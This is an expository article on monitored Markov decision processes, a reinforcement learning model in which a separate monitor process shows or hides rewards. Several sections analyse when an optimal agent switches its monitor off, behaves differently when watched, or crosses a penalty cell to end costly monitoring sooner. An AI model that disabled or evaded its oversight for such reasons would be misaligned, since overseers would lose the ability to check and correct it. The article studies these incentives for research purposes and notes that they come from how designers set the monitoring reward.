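# Monitored Markov decision processes: learning from a reward monitor that can be switched off or fail

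## What is a monitored Markov decision process?

A monitored Markov decision process (Mon-MDP) is a mathematical model of learning by trial and error in which the learner does not always find out how well it did. The model belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program, or a robot controlled by one) acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and learns to favour the actions that bring more reward. Reinforcement learning ordinarily assumes that the agent always receives this number. In a Mon-MDP, the environment still generates a reward at every step, but a second process, the monitor, determines what the agent sees of it, and on some steps the agent sees nothing.

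Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues at the University of Alberta introduced the model in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2024). They note that rewards often come from a person or an instrument such as a camera. The person may leave or the instrument may break, but the agent's behaviour matters just as much while it can't observe its rewards. They argue that the task description should include these gaps, because agents that ignore them can fail in real use.

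The model attaches a second Markov decision process to an ordinary one, so the ordinary one comes first.

### The ordinary Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) has five parts, ⟨S, A, R, P, γ⟩. S is the set of states. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as which grid cell a robot is in. A is the set of actions. The transition function P gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. The reward function R gives the reward r for the current state and action, and r may be partly random.

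"Markov" means that these functions depend only on the current state and action, not on anything that happened earlier. A modeller can always meet this restriction by putting enough of the past into the state. The entire history so far is enough, but, as *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) notes, it may be far too large to use.

The fifth part, the discount factor γ, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and it sets how much later rewards count. The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the discounted sum

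r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 on the fourth step adds 0.97 to the return, and the same reward on the hundred-and-first step adds 0.37. The closer γ is to 1, the more weight the agent gives to distant rewards. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) gives 1/(1 − γ) as the "effective horizon", here 100 steps. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* interprets γ as the chance that the process continues to the next step, so an agent with γ = 0.99 plans as though every step had a 1% chance of being the last.

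A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The Q-value of a state and an action under a policy, Q^π(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. An optimal policy makes these values as large as possible. At least one exists if the states and actions are finite, the rewards are bounded, and P and R stay the same over time. An agent that had the optimal Q-values could act optimally just by choosing the action with the highest value in each state.

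The agent starts out without knowing P or R, so it has to estimate Q-values from experience. Q-learning is one of the most common ways to do it. The agent keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action, and after each step it corrects a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the state the agent reached, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. The bracket is a new estimate of the return, equal to the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Suppose an entry is 0.2, α is 0.5, and the action earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. There is no next action, so the bracket equals 1 and the new entry is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. The table converges to the optimal Q-values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and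 α follows a suitable schedule. To keep exploring, agents commonly use an ε-greedy policy, which takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest entry.

The update rule needs a number r on every step. It contains no provision for a step on which no number comes.

### What the monitor adds

The full list of parts of a Mon-MDP is

⟨S^e, A^e, P^e, R^e, M, S^m, A^m, P^m, R^m, γ⟩

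The parts marked e belong to the environment and, together with γ, form an ordinary MDP. The parts marked m belong to the monitor, which has its own states, actions, transitions and rewards. M is the monitor function, which turns the environment's reward into what the agent sees.

Parisi and colleagues illustrate the model with a household robot that does chores and gets feedback from its owner and from smart sensors around the home. The owner may be out, and the sensors may malfunction or fail to cover a room. The environment state includes the robot's location and what lies on the floor, and the monitor state includes whether the owner is home.

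1. The agent observes the joint state (s^e, s^m). The robot is in the kitchen with a full bucket, and the owner is out.
2. The agent chooses a joint action (a^e, a^m). The robot carries the bucket across the room and does not ask anyone to watch.
3. The environment generates the environment reward r^e, and the monitor generates the monitor reward r^m. The robot spills water, so r^e is negative. Nobody had to spend effort on watching, so r^m is zero.
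4. The monitor function takes r^e, s^m and a^m and returns the proxy reward r̂^e, which is either a number or the symbol ⊥, meaning "unobserved". The agent receives the pair (r̂^e, r^m). With the owner out, the robot receives (⊥, 0).
5. The environment and the monitor each move to their next state. The floor is now wet, and the owner may or may not have come home.

A robot that receives ⊥ learns nothing from the report about its action's worth, unlike a robot that receives 0, which learns that the action was neither good nor bad.

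The table lists what each quantity depends on.

| Quantity | Rule | Depends on | Does the agent see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next environment state | P^e | s^e, a^e | Yes |
| Environment reward r^e | R^e | s^e, a^e | Only through the monitor |
| Next monitor state | P^m | s^m, a^m, s^e, a^e | Yes |
| Monitor reward r^m | R^m | s^m, a^m | Yes |
| Proxy reward r̂^e | M | r^e, s^m, a^m | Yes, as a number or ⊥ |

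What the agent does in the environment can change the monitor, so P^m takes the environment's state and action among its inputs. For example, a robot can walk over to a switch and turn on a camera. The monitor does not affect the environment's state or the environment reward, so neither P^e nor R^e takes any monitor quantity as an input. Turning off the camera doesn't change how wet the floor is or how bad the spill is.

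The monitor function has no direct access to the environment state. If a kitchen sensor can judge the robot only from close by, the monitor state s^m must therefore include the robot's distance from the sensor. Parisi and colleagues list this distance among the things a monitor state may hold, along with the positions of objects and the charge of a device's battery. A designer may make the monitor reward positive or negative, but in most of their examples it is negative because monitoring uses up someone's time or some resource.

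The agent's goal is to choose joint actions that maximise the expected value of

Σ γ^(t−1) (r^e_t + r^m_t), summed over the steps t = 1, 2, 3, …

This sum uses the true environment reward, r^e, even on steps where the agent saw ⊥. The proxy reward could not replace it, because a sum that contains ⊥ has no value. M therefore does not appear in the objective. Changing only what the monitor shows does not change the best policy, only the agent's chance of discovering it. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a human supervisor who gives the rewards and then leaves. The agent gets no more feedback, but its task is the same, since the supervisor would give the same rewards if present.

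*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) describes an ordinary MDP as the special case in which the monitor has one state and one action, the monitor reward is always zero, and r̂^e always equals r^e. A full Mon-MDP hides rewards but not states, whereas the better-known partially observable MDP hides states.

### Why the monitor is separate

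The model's main assumption is the one-way dependence. Parisi and colleagues consider two ways to describe the household robot without it and reject both.

One way to model this is as an MDP with a delayed reward. The robot spills water while the owner is out, and receives a penalty hours later when the owner comes back and sees the wet floor. But the robot then receives the penalty for whatever it is doing at the time, perhaps washing dishes. For the reward to depend on the spill, either the reward function has to depend on past events, which breaks the Markov restriction, or the state has to include a record of everything that might draw a complaint later. The agent also faces a hard credit assignment problem, because it has to work out which of its many earlier actions earned the penalty. Discounting weakens the signal further. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of −10 that arrives 300 steps after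 the spill is worth only about −0.5 at the moment of spilling.

Those are difficulties of size, and a bigger state or a better learning algorithm might overcome them. The remaining objection is more serious. Suppose the water dries before the owner returns, or the robot spills water only where the owner will not look. No penalty ever arrives, and because the delayed-reward description contains no other reward, a robot that hides its spills is doing the task well under that description. In the Mon-MDP, a spill incurs the same penalty whether or not the owner sees it.

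Another way to describe a Mon-MDP is to merge the environment and the monitor into one large state, with the owner's whereabouts as one more fact about the world. The Mon-MDP is then an MDP whose states are the pairs (s^e, s^m) and whose reward is r^e + r^m. But this description leaves out the fact that r^e does not depend on s^m. An agent with a merged state treats "spilling water while the owner is home" and "spilling water while the owner is out" as unrelated situations. It is scolded only in the first, and learns nothing from that about the second. The designer could restore the link by building a representation in which the agent treats the two situations alike, but Parisi and colleagues regard this as a challenge in its own right. Their model provides the link by defining r^e as independent of s^m.

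The separation assumes that being watched does not change what is good. This is clearly right for spilled water but may be wrong for vacuuming, since the noise bothers only someone who is home. A modeller could also include the owner's presence in the environment state, but then the rewards for vacuuming an empty house would be separate rewards, and perhaps nobody would ever report them.

Keeping the two processes separate also has practical benefits. The designer can tell the agent in advance how the monitor works and leave it to discover the environment, or do the reverse. An agent that models the monitor separately can also try unfamiliar actions when the owner is home to react and stay cautious when the house is empty. What it learns about one process remains useful when the other changes, for example when the same owner assigns new chores or the robot moves to a similar home with no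 monitoring. Mohammedalamen and Bowling's plant-watering robot is meant for this kind of situation. A sensor in every pot would cost too much and people cannot comment all day, but the plants still need water when the household is away.

### Three small grids

Parisi and colleagues study the model on a 3×3 grid. The agent starts in the top-left cell and moves with four environment actions, LEFT, RIGHT, UP and DOWN. Reaching the goal gives an environment reward of +1 and ends the episode. Otherwise the episode ends after 50 steps. The grid comes in three versions.

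In the Simple version, every other environment reward is 0. Along with each move, the agent picks one of two monitor actions, MONITOR ME or NO-OP (do nothing). If it asks for monitoring, it sees the environment reward for that step and receives a monitor reward of −0.2. If it does nothing, it sees ⊥ and receives a monitor reward of 0. The monitor has only one state, so each request lasts for a single step.

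The Penalty version keeps this monitor and adds penalty cells, which give an environment reward of −10. Moving right from the start leads over penalty cells, while the safe route to the goal begins by going down.

The Button version keeps the penalty cells and takes the request away. Monitoring is now ON or OFF, and the agent changes it by hitting a button on the bottom wall of the bottom-right cell. Written out in full, the monitor is:

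- **States:** S^m = {ON, OFF}. At the start of an episode each has probability ½.
- **Actions:** A^m = {NO-OP}. The agent has no dedicated way to operate the monitor.
- **Transitions, P^m:** if s^e is the bottom-right cell and a^e is DOWN, the monitor state flips, from OFF to ON or from ON to OFF. Otherwise it stays as it was.
- **Monitor function, M:** r̂^e = r^e if s^m = ON, and r̂^e = ⊥ if s^m = OFF.
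- **Monitor reward, R^m:** r^m = −0.2 if s^m = ON, and r^m = 0 if s^m = OFF.

(An appendix to the paper ties the visibility and the cost to the monitor's next state instead of its current one. The version above follows the paper's main text. It also fits the general definition better, because the next monitor state depends on the agent's move in the environment, and R^m does not take that move as an input.)

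An agent stands in the bottom-right cell with the monitor OFF and chooses DOWN three times in a row. Each time, it bumps into the wall and the environment reward is 0. On the first bump the agent receives (⊥, 0), and the monitor switches ON. On the second it receives (0, −0.2), and the monitor switches OFF. On the third it receives (⊥, 0) again. The agent lost 0.2 in reward on the second bump but learned that bumping into this wall is harmless.

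Without discounting, five monitored steps cancel out the reward for reaching the goal, and keeping the monitor ON for a whole episode of 50 steps lowers the return by 10, as much as one penalty cell does. When all the rewards are known, monitoring only lowers the return in these grids, so under the best policy the agent never asks for it or, in the Button version, switches it off on the way to the goal.

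The Button grid also illustrates the argument against a merged state. With nine cells and four moves, there are at most 36 environment rewards to learn. An agent that merged the cell with the monitor state would have 72 entries to fill, and it would never observe a reward for the 36 with the monitor OFF. An agent that keeps the two separate needs only 36 entries, and it can observe the reward for each while the monitor is ON.

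Later papers reuse the button with changes. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) puts it in the starting cell of most of its grids and adds a monitor reward of −2 for finishing an episode with the monitor ON. Kazemipour and colleagues let the monitor show the reward only with some probability ρ when it is ON, and the agent receives the monitor reward of −0.2 either way. The agent cannot control some monitors at all. For example, Parisi and colleagues' Limited-Time monitor starts each episode ON, stays ON with probability 0.8 at every step, and remains OFF once it has switched off. The agent therefore gets about five steps of feedback per episode on average and can only choose how to use them.

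### Silence and false report

In all three grids, the monitor fails only by returning ⊥, as happens when an owner is absent or a sensor has a flat battery. The general definition of M also allows the monitor to report a number that differs from the true reward. Parisi and colleagues mention human mistakes and faulty instruments as causes. For example, an owner might praise the robot for a clean floor without having noticed a puddle behind the door.

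Missing rewards and false rewards are very different problems for a learner, because the agent can recognise a missing reward but can't distinguish a false one from a true one. When the monitor gives no feedback it returns ⊥, which is not a number, so the agent can't mistake it for a reward of zero. Suppose the agent keeps a running average of the rewards it has observed for each environment state and action. If the monitor returns ⊥ on all of a thousand visits to one state and action, that entry stays blank and the agent can tell that it has no data. If the monitor falsely reports zero each time instead, the entry is 0 with a thousand observations behind it, and the agent has every reason to trust it.

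Even moderate errors in a monitor's reports can do damage. Practitioners often clip rewards to the range from −1 to 1 before training, and a monitor that did this in the Penalty grid would report the goal's +1 correctly but each penalty cell's −10 as −1. Walking over a penalty cell would then look no worse than the negative reward for five steps of monitoring.

A monitor is truthful if it shows either the true environment reward or ⊥. Much of the theory assumes this. Kazemipour and colleagues adopt the assumption explicitly to rule out pathological cases, such as a monitor that always returns 0.

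A truthful monitor can still give misleading feedback. M takes the environment reward as an input, so a truthful monitor may hide some rewards and show others according to their size. One of the test monitors in *Beyond Optimism* hides non-zero rewards half the time and always shows zeros, so an agent that knew the rule could infer from ⊥ that the reward was not zero. If a chore's reward were +1 or −1 with equal chance and its owner reported only the +1s, every report would be true, but the reports would average +1 while the chore's real average is 0. This problem does not arise in the three grids, where whether the agent sees the reward depends on the monitor's state or the agent's own request, not on the size of the reward.

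## What does an optimal policy do with the monitor once the rewards are known?

Missing and misleading reports are a problem for an agent that is still learning its rewards. Such an agent may gain by giving up some reward to get reports. Suppose instead that the agent already knows the average reward for every environment state and action, and how the environment and the monitor respond to its actions. It learns nothing from further reports, so what it should do with the monitor depends only on the monitor reward and on how far it must detour to reach the switch.

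### The Bellman equation on joint states

The standard tool for working out optimal behaviour in an MDP is the Bellman equation. It expresses the value of an action as the reward it earns now plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. Write s and a for the joint state and joint action, and R̄^e and R̄^m for the average environment reward and the average monitor reward. The optimal Q-values of a Mon-MDP then satisfy

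Q*(s, a) = R̄^e(s^e, a^e) + R̄^m(s^m, a^m) + γ Σ P^e(s′^e | s^e, a^e) P^m(s′^m | s^m, a^m, s^e, a^e) max Q*(s′, a′)

The sum runs over all possible next joint states s′, and the maximum is over the joint actions a′ available there.

The monitor function M doesn't appear in this equation or in the agent's objective. Parisi and colleagues conclude that every Mon-MDP has an optimal policy, even if its monitor always returns ⊥, although an agent might have no way to learn that policy. Kazemipour and colleagues test one button monitor that shows every observable reward while it is ON and another that shows them only 5% of the time. Learning the rewards is much harder with the second, but an agent that already knew them all would treat the two monitors identically.

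Rewards may be partly random, so even an agent that knows the reward distribution cannot predict exactly what it will receive on a given step. Seeing the reward still would not help it, because the future depends on the next joint state, which the agent observes anyway, and not on the random part of the current reward.

In a simple example from *Beyond Optimism*, an agent stands near the left end of a corridor with a small coin at that end and a large coin at the far right. It can push a button to turn on a monitor that gives a reward of −1 per step while on. If γ is high enough, the optimal policy is to walk to the large coin without pushing the button, so the agent collects the large reward but never observes it.

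### Splitting the return

The return is a sum of environment rewards and monitor rewards, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. For any policy π, therefore,

Q^π(s, a) = Q_e^π(s, a) + Q_m^π(s, a)

where Q_e^π adds up the discounted environment rewards and Q_m^π the discounted monitor rewards. If the policy chooses its environment actions without regard to the monitor state, the environment part depends only on s^e and a^e, and Parisi and colleagues write it in that form. The monitor part depends on the environment state and action as well, because a move in the environment can change the monitor's next state.

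It is tempting to find the best value of each part separately and add the two. This does not work in general, because the best policy for one part may not be the best for the other. Parisi and colleagues show how badly it can fail with three cells in a row, A, B and C. The agent starts in B. Moving to A earns an environment reward of 1 and ends the episode, and moving to C earns a monitor reward of 1 and ends the episode. Staying in B earns nothing. With γ = 0.99, an agent that computes the two parts separately gets these values:

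| Action in B | Best environment part | Best monitor part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Move to C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.98 |

The agent stays in B for ever and earns nothing. The 0.99 in the environment column assumes that it will go to A next, and the 0.99 in the monitor column assumes that it will go to C, but it can't do both. (The example stretches the definition a little. Its monitor has one state and one action, so strictly R^m could not reward one move and not the other. The arithmetic is the same in a monitor with enough states to tell them apart.)

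The split is safe for comparing two whole policies. Take the best policy that changes the monitor's state and the best policy that leaves it alone, both starting from the same joint state. Write V_e and V_m for the environment and monitor parts of each policy's expected return. Changing the monitor pays exactly when

V_m(change) − V_m(leave) > V_e(leave) − V_e(change)

The left side is the monitor reward gained by the change, and the right side is the environment return lost in making it. If the agent has a dedicated monitor action that it can take alongside any move, as in the Simple and Penalty grids, the right side is zero and any gain justifies the change. If the agent has to walk to a button, the gain must make up for the return lost on the detour.

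Suppose the monitor pays r^m on every step while it is ON and nothing while it is OFF. The sign of r^m then settles which way the agent leans:

- **r^m < 0:** the agent gains by switching the monitor OFF, and does so unless the switch is too far away.
- **r^m = 0:** there is nothing to gain either way. The agent is indifferent to the monitor's state and won't make a detour to change it.
- **r^m > 0:** the agent keeps the monitor ON, and may go out of its way to switch it on.

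### When a detour to the button pays

Suppose the goal is L = 4 steps away, and reaching it gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode. The monitor starts ON and gives a reward of −c on every step that begins with it ON. The agent can press a button on step k = 2, which lengthens its route by d = 1 step.

If the agent ignores the button, it reaches the goal on step L and pays for all L steps. Its return is

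γ^(L−1) − c (1 − γ^L)/(1 − γ)

If it presses the button, it reaches the goal on step L + d but pays only for the first k steps, including the one on which it presses. Its return is

γ^(L+d−1) − c (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ)

The second is larger than the first if

c (γ^k − γ^L)/(1 − γ) > γ^(L−1) (1 − γ^d)

This is the general rule again, with the saving in monitoring costs on the left and the price of a later arrival on the right. At γ = 0.99 the left side is 1.950c and the right side is 0.0097, so the agent breaks even at a cost of about 0.005 per step. The usual cost in these grids is 0.2, forty times as much:

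| Choice at c = 0.2 | Environment part | Monitor part | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the monitor ON | 0.970 | −0.788 | 0.182 |
| Switch it OFF | 0.961 | −0.398 | 0.563 |

The detour reduces a patient agent's return only slightly, because arriving one step later barely discounts the goal reward. The delay matters more for a less patient agent, so the break-even penalty for monitoring rises to 0.047 at γ = 0.9 and to 0.17 at γ = 0.5, which is still below 0.2. The distance to the button also matters. If the agent can't press the button before step 4, the left side is zero or negative, and no penalty is high enough to justify the detour. The agent then does better to walk straight to the goal and incur the monitoring penalty all the way.

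In most of the grids in *Beyond Optimism*, the agent can press the button on its first step, and the extra penalty for finishing with the monitor ON is twice the reward for the large coin. Switching the monitor off in those grids would be worthwhile even if the penalty per step were close to zero.

The same paper pairs the button with River Swim, a row of six states in which a current pushes the agent to the left. Swimming right from the last state earns a reward of 1, and the button is at the opposite end, in state 0. Without a monitor, the optimal policy is always to swim right. If the monitor is ON, the optimal policy is to go left, press the button, and then swim right. Reaching the right-hand end does not end the task, so a monitor that stayed ON would keep giving a reward of −0.2 per step, a discounted total of −20 if the task went on forever. According to the optimal Q-values, the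 best position is therefore the far right if the monitor is OFF and the button if it is ON.

### With no monitor reward, the agent can behave the same watched and unwatched

An agent that heads for the button when the monitor is ON and for the goal when the monitor is OFF behaves differently when watched. In these examples, this difference comes entirely from the monitor reward. If r^m is always zero, at least one optimal policy ignores the monitor.

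To prove this, let Q^e(s^e, a^e) be the optimal Q-values of the environment on its own. We guess that they also solve the joint problem, so that Q*(s, a) = Q^e(s^e, a^e) for every monitor state and monitor action. We then substitute this guess into the right side of the Bellman equation.

1. The term R̄^m is zero and drops out.
2. The maximum over next actions is now max Q^e(s′^e, a′^e), which has the same value for every next monitor state s′^m.
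3. The sum over s′^m therefore only adds up the probabilities P^m, and these come to 1.
4. What remains is R̄^e(s^e, a^e) + γ Σ P^e(s′^e | s^e, a^e) max Q^e(s′^e, a′^e). This is the right side of the environment's own Bellman equation, so it equals Q^e(s^e, a^e).

The guess satisfies the joint equation, which has only one bounded solution when rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, so the guess is correct. A policy that depends only on s^e and takes an action with the highest Q^e is optimal in every monitor state. A robot that follows this policy carries the bucket equally carefully whether or not its owner is home.

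The result holds for at least one optimal policy, but not necessarily for all of them, because there may be ties. If two routes to the goal are equally good, a robot could take one when watched and the other when not, and still be optimal. A designer who wants the same behaviour in both cases has to add a tie-breaking rule that does not use the monitor state.

A constant nonzero monitor reward can change which policy is optimal in a task that ends at a goal, since a negative reward favors finishing sooner and a positive one favors finishing later. If the task never ends, the constant adds the same amount to every policy's return, so the optimal policy stays the same. The proof also relies on the model's one-way dependence, because step 3 works only if the monitor does not influence P^e. The result therefore does not extend to a supervisor who can stop the agent, since that supervisor does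 influence P^e.

### When the cost changes the task itself

A monitoring cost can affect much more than whether the agent visits a button. In the example with the goal four steps away, suppose the button is broken and the monitor stays ON until the episode ends. Suppose also that there is a two-step shortcut whose first step lands on a penalty cell with a reward of −10.

With γ = 0.99, the safe route has a return of 0.970 − 3.940c, and the shortcut has a return of −9.010 − 1.990c. The shortcut is better once c exceeds about 5.1. Above that value, the optimal policy crosses the penalty cell because avoiding two steps of monitoring more than makes up for the damage. This is optimal even though the agent has learned the −10 penalty exactly, because the objective adds the two kinds of reward together, so a gain in one can offset a loss in the other.

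A cost of 5.1 per step is far above anything in the published grids, but a much lower cost is enough to make the agent accept milder damage. At c = 0.2, with the button still broken, the agent would accept any penalty below about 0.41 for the same shortcut. In the plant-watering task of Mohammedalamen and Bowling, spilling water on the floor carries a penalty of 0.2, so a robot that incurred this monitoring cost on every step would accept one spill to finish two steps early. In *Beyond Optimism*, the small coin is worth 0.1 and the large one 1. If the monitor could not be switched off and the small coin were one step away, an agent with a monitoring cost of 0.2 per step would choose the small coin once the large one was five steps further.

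If the button in the penalty example is repaired, the agent can switch the monitor off on step 2 of the safe route. Both routes then have exactly two monitored steps, so the monitoring costs cancel out and the shortcut is worse at any value of c. The cost can therefore make the agent take a harmful route only if that route ends the monitoring sooner than the button does. In the 3×3 Button grid, the agent can press the button on its fifth step, by which time it has incurred about 0.98 in discounted costs, so crossing a penalty cell to avoid part of that would not be worthwhile.

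Even there, the negative monitor reward affects what the agent does. Parisi and colleagues trained an agent with one table of Q-values for environment rewards and another for monitor rewards, and had it choose the action with the highest sum. In the starting cell with the monitor ON, going down, along the safe path, had the highest environment value. Going right, over the penalty cells, had the highest monitor value, since it was the quickest way to end the episode and stop the negative monitor rewards, and the monitor table did not include the −10 penalty. Walking into the walls of the corner had the highest sum, so the agent did that, for the same reason that the agent in the three-cell example stays in B.

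### Invariant and trivial Mon-MDPs

Parisi and colleagues call a Mon-MDP *invariant* if it is solvable and at least one policy is optimal both for the sum of environment and monitor rewards and for the environment rewards alone. The agent may still have to choose its monitor actions carefully, but it never has to do anything in the environment that it would not do without a monitor. By the proof above, every solvable Mon-MDP with r^m = 0 is invariant.

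A *trivial* Mon-MDP is an invariant one in which the monitor has no effect, so it is equivalent to an ordinary MDP. Kazemipour and colleagues include such a case in their tests, using what they call the Full monitor, to see how well an agent explores when it has no difficulty seeing the rewards.

The original paper and its appendix contain six test cases on the 3×3 grid:

| Test case | Monitor reward | Optimal policy when the rewards are known | Invariant? |
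|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | −0.2 for each request | Goes to the goal and never asks | Yes |
| Penalty | −0.2 for each request | Goes round the penalty cells to the goal and never asks | Yes |
| Button | −0.2 for each step ON | Goes round the penalty cells to the goal, and switches the monitor OFF on the way if it started ON | No |
| N-Monitor | −0.2 for asking the one monitor that is on, +0.001 for asking any other | Goes to the goal, asking only monitors that are off | Yes |
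| Limited-Time | Always 0 | Goes to the goal | Yes |
| Limited-Use | +1 for reaching the goal with the monitor's battery empty | Turns the monitor ON, waits for the battery to run down, then goes to the goal | No |

The Button grid is not invariant because pressing the button means bumping into a wall, which an agent maximizing only environment reward would never do. In Limited-Use, using the monitor carries no penalty, but its battery holds seven units of charge and loses one on each step with the monitor ON. The optimal policy is to wait, for example by walking into walls, until the battery is empty. At γ = 0.99, a delay of eight steps reduces the value of the goal by less than 8%, while emptying the battery doubles the reward for reaching it.

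Invariance makes the agent's problem easier because the two rewards don't conflict, so the agent can first work out the best moves in the environment and then choose monitor actions to go with them. Parisi and colleagues proved that a learner that does this reaches an optimal policy in invariant Mon-MDPs if it can explore everything and see every reward often enough. They ran it 100 times on each test case. With no noise in the rewards, it succeeded in every run on Simple, Penalty and N-Monitor, and in none on Button or Limited-Use. Limited-Time is also invariant, but the learner succeeded in only 72 runs within the 10,000 steps allowed, because the monitor often switches off before the agent has seen enough rewards to learn from.

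### The designer decides where the agent ends up

In almost all the published test cases, an agent that knows the rewards has a reason to end up unmonitored. *Beyond Optimism* states that no optimal policy in its own collection needs monitoring. Its Level Up monitor, for instance, shows rewards only after the agent has taken a correct sequence of monitor actions, each with a penalty of 0.2, so an agent that already knows the rewards takes none of them. In the plant-watering task of Mohammedalamen and Bowling, each request also carries a penalty of 0.2, and the best policy waters the plants without making any requests. Limited-Use differs in that the agent benefits from keeping the monitor ON for a while, but it also ends up unmonitored, with a flat battery.

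This pattern results from how the researchers set r^m. They wanted test cases in which an agent has to accept a negative reward to learn, and the penalty that makes learning hard also gives the agent a reason to avoid monitoring afterwards. The experiments are not evidence that capable agents tend to escape oversight, since a positive r^m would encourage them to stay monitored.

A designer who wants the agent to stay monitored can give it a small reward b for each step with the monitor ON, but b has to fall within limits. If the monitor starts OFF in the earlier example with the goal four steps away, pressing the button on step 2 gives the agent b on steps 3, 4 and 5 but delays the goal by one step. At γ = 0.99, pressing the button increases the discounted return if b is above about 0.0033.

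The bonus b has an upper limit above which the agent won't finish the task, because reaching the goal ends the episode and stops the bonuses. An agent one step from the goal, with the monitor ON, can finish for a return of 1 + b or, if there is no time limit, stay away forever for a return of b/(1 − γ). Staying away is better if b exceeds (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.0101 for γ = 0.99. The agent therefore turns its monitor on with a bonus of either 0.005 or 0.02, but completes the task only with the smaller one. The bonus of 0.001 in N-Monitor is about a tenth of the upper limit, so the agent there still goes to the goal.

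## When is it worth switching the monitor on in order to learn?

An agent that doesn't yet know the rewards has an extra reason to switch the monitor on, because a single observed reward may change what it does on every later step. Whether that justifies the penalty for monitoring depends mainly on how unsure the agent is and how long it can use what it learns.

### What one report is worth

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at each of an endless series of steps. The safe action has an environment reward of 0. The risky action's environment reward is either always +1 or always −1, and the agent assigns probability p to +1. On any step the agent can ask for monitoring, which shows it its action's environment reward and adds a monitor reward of −c. If it doesn't ask, it sees ⊥. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 10 if it starts now and 9 if it starts on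 the next step.

Let p = 0.4. Without any monitoring, taking the risky action for ever is worth 10 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −2, so the agent does better to stay with the safe action, which is worth 0. Now suppose it takes the risky action once and asks:

- On that step, the expected environment reward is −0.2 and the monitor reward is −c.
- With probability 0.4 the agent sees +1. It then repeats the risky action for ever without asking again, which is worth 9.
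- With probability 0.6 it sees −1 and switches to the safe action, which is worth 0.

The total is −0.2 − c + 0.4 × 9 = 3.4 − c, so the agent should ask whenever the penalty c is below 3.4. That threshold is seventeen times the usual penalty of 0.2 in the published grids.

At p = 0.6 the agent would take the risky action even without monitoring, for a value of 2. Switching the monitor on once raises this to 5.6 − c, a gain of 3.6 − c. The report is useful here because it may lead the agent to stop taking the risky action.

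| p | Never monitoring | One monitored trial | Gain from the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | −0.45 − c | −0.45 − c |
| 0.4 | 0 | 3.4 − c | 3.4 − c |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4.5 − c | 4.5 − c |
| 0.6 | 2 | 5.6 − c | 3.6 − c |
| 1 | 10 | 10 − c | −c |

In general the gain is 11p − 1 − c for p up to ½ and 9(1 − p) − c for p above ½. It is largest at p = ½, where the agent has no idea which action is better. At p = 1 the agent is already certain, so the report adds nothing and the gain is −c.

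The gain falls faster on the left because the agent has to take the risky action to see its reward. If p is below 1/11 (about 0.09), the trial isn't worth making even with no monitoring cost. With a monitoring cost of 0.2, the trial is worth making for any p between about 0.11 and 0.98.

A report has no value if it can't change any later choice, however unsure the agent is about the reward. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that incur a fixed penalty for each reward they observe, and note that some states are unavoidable. The starting position in chess, for example, occurs once in every game under any policy, so its reward doesn't affect which policy is best. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, tested an agent that planned by simulating possible futures. On a task with two forced moves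 followed by a fork, it asked to see the rewards at the fork but not on the forced moves.

### Observe early, then stop

A report is worth more the earlier it comes. In the example with p = 0.4, an agent that takes the safe action for k steps before its monitored trial gets a total of 0.9^k (3.4 − c), so waiting seven steps reduces the total by more than half.

Deadlines have a similar effect. Suppose that p = 0.6, there is no discounting, and the task ends after n more steps. The gain from asking now is 0.4(n − 1) − c, because the agent can use the answer on only n − 1 steps. With a penalty of c = 2, asking is worthwhile if more than six steps remain.

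Once it is no longer worth asking to see the reward, it is usually never worth asking again. Krueger and colleagues explain why this holds in the bandit problem, a task with a single state and several actions. An agent that doesn't ask has the same information on the next step but less time left to use it, so a report can only be less valuable than before. Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (2023), conclude that the agent only has to decide when to stop asking.

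Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026), in *The Price of Knowledge*, prove that a learner loses nothing by doing all its monitoring first and then stopping for good. Their proof turns any policy into one that works this way. The new policy simulates the old one and carries out its monitored rounds first, in the same order. It then picks at random one of the actions that the old policy would have taken unmonitored, and repeats that action until the end. Because the rewards don't change over time and the old policy learned nothing from its unmonitored rounds, the new policy sees the same reports with the same probabilities and does equally well on average. The result holds even when the penalty for observing differs between actions.

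One report is enough in the example above because the risky action's reward never varies. With noisy rewards, the agent needs more reports and has to look further ahead to judge their value. Suppose it knows that action A gives 0.6 on average, and has seen action B give 1 four times out of ten and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.4. One more success would raise B's average only to 5/11, or about 0.45, so the agent would still choose A. An agent that considers only the next report would therefore see no value in it and stop asking, although six successes in a row would raise B's average above A's. Krueger and colleagues warn that such short-sighted calculations make agents stop asking too soon. Their rule estimates how many reports in a row it would take to change the agent's choice, and compares the total penalty for requesting them with the loss the agent expects from committing now.

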